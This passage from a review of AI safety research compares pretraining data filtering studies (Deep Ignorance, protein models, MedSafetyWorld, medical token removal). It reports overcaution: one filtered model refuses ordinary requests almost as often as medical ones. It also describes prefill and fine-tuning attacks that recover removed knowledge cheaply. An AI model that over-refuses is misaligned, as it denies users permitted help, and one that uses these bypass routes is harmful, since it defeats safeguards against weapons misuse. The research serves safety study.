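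Developers have tested stricter filters mainly for weapons. Chen, Tucker and colleagues at Anthropic (*Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, 2025) used a classifier to remove information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, then pretrained models from scratch. The models kept their useful abilities, while accuracy on a test of harmful capabilities fell by 33% relative to the level of random guessing, which still leaves much of the harmful ability in place.

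### Removing dangerous knowledge

A stricter filter can remove more. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed text related to biological threats from the training data of 6.9B-parameter models. They used a language model to compile a list of technical terms, and their strictest filter dropped every document with at least two of those terms, which was 8.4% of the pretraining documents. A milder version ran a classifier on the flagged documents from the last stage of training and kept those it labeled harmless. They tested the models with multiple-choice questions about harmless biology, as a proxy for dangerous knowledge.

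The filtered models did badly on these questions and no worse than the unfiltered model on unrelated ones. They also resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of text about biological threats. Safeguards added after pretraining failed with less than a tenth as much fine-tuning. But the filtered models could still use dangerous information placed in the prompt, for example by a search tool. None of the defences O'Brien and colleagues tried withstood fine-tuning combined with retrieval.

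A newer study seems to contradict the result on durability. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) trained models with 8 million to 3 billion parameters to predict missing amino acids in proteins, with and without viral proteins in the training data. Filtering hurt the larger models more. Between the smallest and largest sizes, unfiltered models improved by 0.196 on a correlation scale at predicting how mutations affect viral proteins, while filtered models improved by only 0.071. On other proteins, both improved by about 0.23. But at 3 billion parameters, further training on the excluded proteins restored general prediction of viral sequences for $47 to $79 of computing time.

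Most of the apparent conflict comes from the units. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that one of the fine-tuning runs in *Deep Ignorance* would cost about $50. They treat 10,000 steps as roughly the amount of fine-tuning needed to recover the lost knowledge, whereas O'Brien and colleagues present 10,000 steps as the length of attack their models resisted. The table compares the two. The shares and the number of fine-tuning tokens for the protein model are new calculations from the published figures.

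| | *Deep Ignorance*, 6.9B | Protein model, 3B |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining tokens | 550 billion | 315 billion |
| Fine-tuning tokens | 0.3 billion | 0.8 to 1.3 billion |
| Share of pretraining | 0.06% | 0.2% to 0.4% |
| Estimated cost | about $50 | $47 to $79 |

By these figures, the protein filter was, if anything, the harder one to undo. A filter that survives 10,000 steps is much more durable than a refusal that disappears within a few hundred, but a cost of $50 won't stop a determined attacker who has the weights and suitable data. The estimates leave out the work of finding that data. Protein sequences are mostly public, but a good collection of text on a dangerous subject may take more effort to assemble.

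Recovery may take more computation in larger models. In Maiwald and colleagues' protein models, it took more at each larger size, and also a larger share of the computation used in the original training. Rathi and Radford found that this share fell with size in language models. The two trends are not directly comparable, because Rathi and Radford trained larger models on more text, while Maiwald and colleagues trained every size on the same amount of data.

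Filtering has a clearer advantage when fine-tuning weakens safeguards by accident. Fine-tuning on school maths weakened the refusals of SafeLM and its comparison models, but maths problems can't teach a model virology that it never learned. But related material can restore part of the ability. When Maiwald and colleagues fine-tuned the filtered 3B model only on measurements from non-viral proteins, its predictions for viral proteins closed 63% of the original gap. The unfiltered model also improved with the same training, so it stayed ahead. Scale, an AI company, and its academic partners report that harmful knowledge may persist in the hidden layers of filtered biology models such as Evo 2, where common techniques can recover it.

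### Harmful answers learned from harmless facts

Li, Tang and colleagues studied this problem under full control by building MedSafetyWorld, an artificial world with 10,000 invented drugs and 1,500 invented health effects, some of them unsafe. Its texts include forward statements, which give the effect of a drug, and reverse statements, which name a drug that causes a given effect. Only reverse statements about unsafe effects count as harmful, because they answer the question of how to hurt someone, while a forward statement about an unsafe effect is a harmless warning.

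The researchers trained models with 135 million parameters on about 2.5 billion tokens of such text, then taught them to refuse harmful questions. They attacked the models either by supplying the first word or label of the answer and letting the model continue, or by fine-tuning the model on harmless examples. An attack succeeded if the model named a correct drug.

| Pretraining text | Success with a supplied beginning | Success after harmless fine-tuning | Accuracy on safe questions |
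|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful statements removed | 30.6% | 43.2% | – |
| Harmful statements rewritten as warnings | 43.0% | 62.0% | – |
| All unsafe effects removed | near zero | near zero | 53.9% |
| Harmful statements removed, safety verdicts added | 7.6% | 2.2% | 75.0% |

The model in the first row was trained on no harmful statements but could still infer them. It learned from forward statements that a certain drug causes heart failure, and from reverse statements about safe effects how to go from an effect to a drug. Removing every mention of unsafe effects prevented this, but accuracy on safe questions fell from 73.5% to 53.9%. Part of that loss may be unavoidable, because questions about a drug's side effects count as safe even when the effects are unsafe, and this model had not learned any unsafe effects. If such questions make up a third of the test and the model gets them all wrong,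 its score would fall to about 49% even if its accuracy on the rest stayed at 73.5%.

These runs provide less evidence about whether exposure helps. Testing that would require comparing the filtered model with one trained on everything, and Li, Tang and colleagues plot that baseline but quote no attack rates for it when discussing their results. The fine-tuning test is also hard to interpret because the paper describes its data in two ways, as examples that go from safe effects to drugs and as examples that go from pairs of drugs to their effects. The first would give the model practice at answering the kind of question it is supposed to refuse when the effect is unsafe, so it would be a much harsher test than ordinary harmless fine-tuning.

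Rewriting did worse than removal here, whereas SafeLM's rewritten pages reduced successful attacks. The difference makes sense because rewriting can take an insult out of a text, but explaining that a fact is dangerous leaves the fact in. For example, a warning that a certain drug causes heart failure still names the drug.

The artificial world probably makes the missing answers easier to infer than real text does. The researchers expressed each link between a drug and an effect in as many as 1,400 different wordings, so the model saw even obscure facts many times. The names of rare pathogens and the steps for growing them don't appear that often on the web, and a model can't recover a laboratory protocol by reversing a sentence. The experiment shows that filtering the most explicit text can fail, but it doesn't show how often it would fail for real weapons.

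### Refusing a subject the model never learned

If a model must learn about harmful subjects in order to refuse requests about them, removing a subject from its training data should make those refusals worse. Rathi and Radford tested this with medicine as a harmless substitute for dangerous knowledge. They trained models with up to 1.8 billion parameters on educational web pages and compared ways of removing medical content. One method dropped whole documents, and another replaced only the medical tokens with a placeholder.

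Removing tokens was far more effective than removing whole documents. The largest model trained with tokens removed predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computation. With documents removed, the equivalent unfiltered model used about 1/30 of the computation. By this measure, both methods were more effective on larger models.

The researchers then trained the 1.8B models to refuse medical questions while answering ordinary ones, and repeated this stage with three random seeds. The model trained with token removal refused new medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing noticeably more ordinary requests. The model trained with document removal did worse than the unfiltered model, refusing ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones.

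Rathi and Radford attribute the improvement to the task's simplicity. A model that has never trained on medical words can recognise a medical question because it looks unfamiliar. This doesn't work for toxic language, since most insults are made of common words that are abusive only in combination. Their probes support the explanation, because the filtered models could separate medical from non-medical text nearly as well as the unfiltered model but had trouble telling neurology from infectious disease.

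That weakness makes the method less useful. A developer usually wants a model to answer questions about vaccines and refuse questions about spreading a disease. A model that recognises the whole field only as unfamiliar would have to refuse both. The experiment rewarded that behaviour because every medical question in it was one the model should refuse.

### Knowledge a model should lack, behaviour it should recognise

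These results suggest a way to reconcile the 4chan study with the case for filtering. Removal would suit knowledge that a model should lack, such as knowledge about weapons, while exposure would suit behaviour that it should recognise and avoid, such as rudeness. The results from *Deep Ignorance* and the steered 4chan models fit this rule. SafeLM's safest-only model, which complied with more harmful requests than the unfiltered one, fits it less firmly.

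Other results fit it poorly. Toxic language is behaviour, but in DeepMind's experiment the models trained on filtered text remained less toxic after detoxification in nearly every comparison. Tice and colleagues also studied behaviour. After post-training, their filtered model did better than the one trained on a natural amount of text about AI, and the model given extra misaligned examples throughout pretraining did better than both. That ordering would make sense if a model trained on a moderate amount of bad text learns to imitate the behaviour without learning to represent it clearly. Either removing the text or adding more could then help. The steered 4chan models don't match this pattern, though, because they were least toxic with a moderate share of 4chan text.

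The two categories also overlap. Users of 4chan's /pol/ board have coded ways to express hatred, and a model has to know the code to recognise the hatred. A developer who wants a model to moderate a forum would want to keep that knowledge. Fraud overlaps in the other direction, because a model can write a convincing scam from general knowledge of banks and polite letters. Removing descriptions of scams might leave most of that ability while making the model worse at recognising scams.

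Removing a kind of harmful text from pretraining works best under two conditions. The model can't rebuild the ability from the remaining text or find the information with a search tool, and the later safeguard doesn't have to make fine distinctions within the removed subject. Abusive language meets neither condition, since a model can assemble insults from ordinary words and has to discuss racism without being racist. A detailed weapons protocol comes closer to meeting the first, at least when the model has no access to search. Whether it meets the second depends on how much nearby biology the developer wants the model to explain.

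The models from *Deep Ignorance* would allow a direct test of the second question. O'Brien and colleagues did not instruction-tune them, but the filtered and unfiltered models are public. Researchers could train both to refuse questions about biological threats and answer other questions about biology, then count the errors of each kind. If the filtered model refused more of the dangerous questions than the unfiltered one, without also refusing more of the harmless ones, filtering would have done little to weaken its ability to recognize dangerous questions. If it confused dangerous questions with harmless ones, developers would face the same trade-off with dangerous knowledge that Li and colleagues describe for toxic language.
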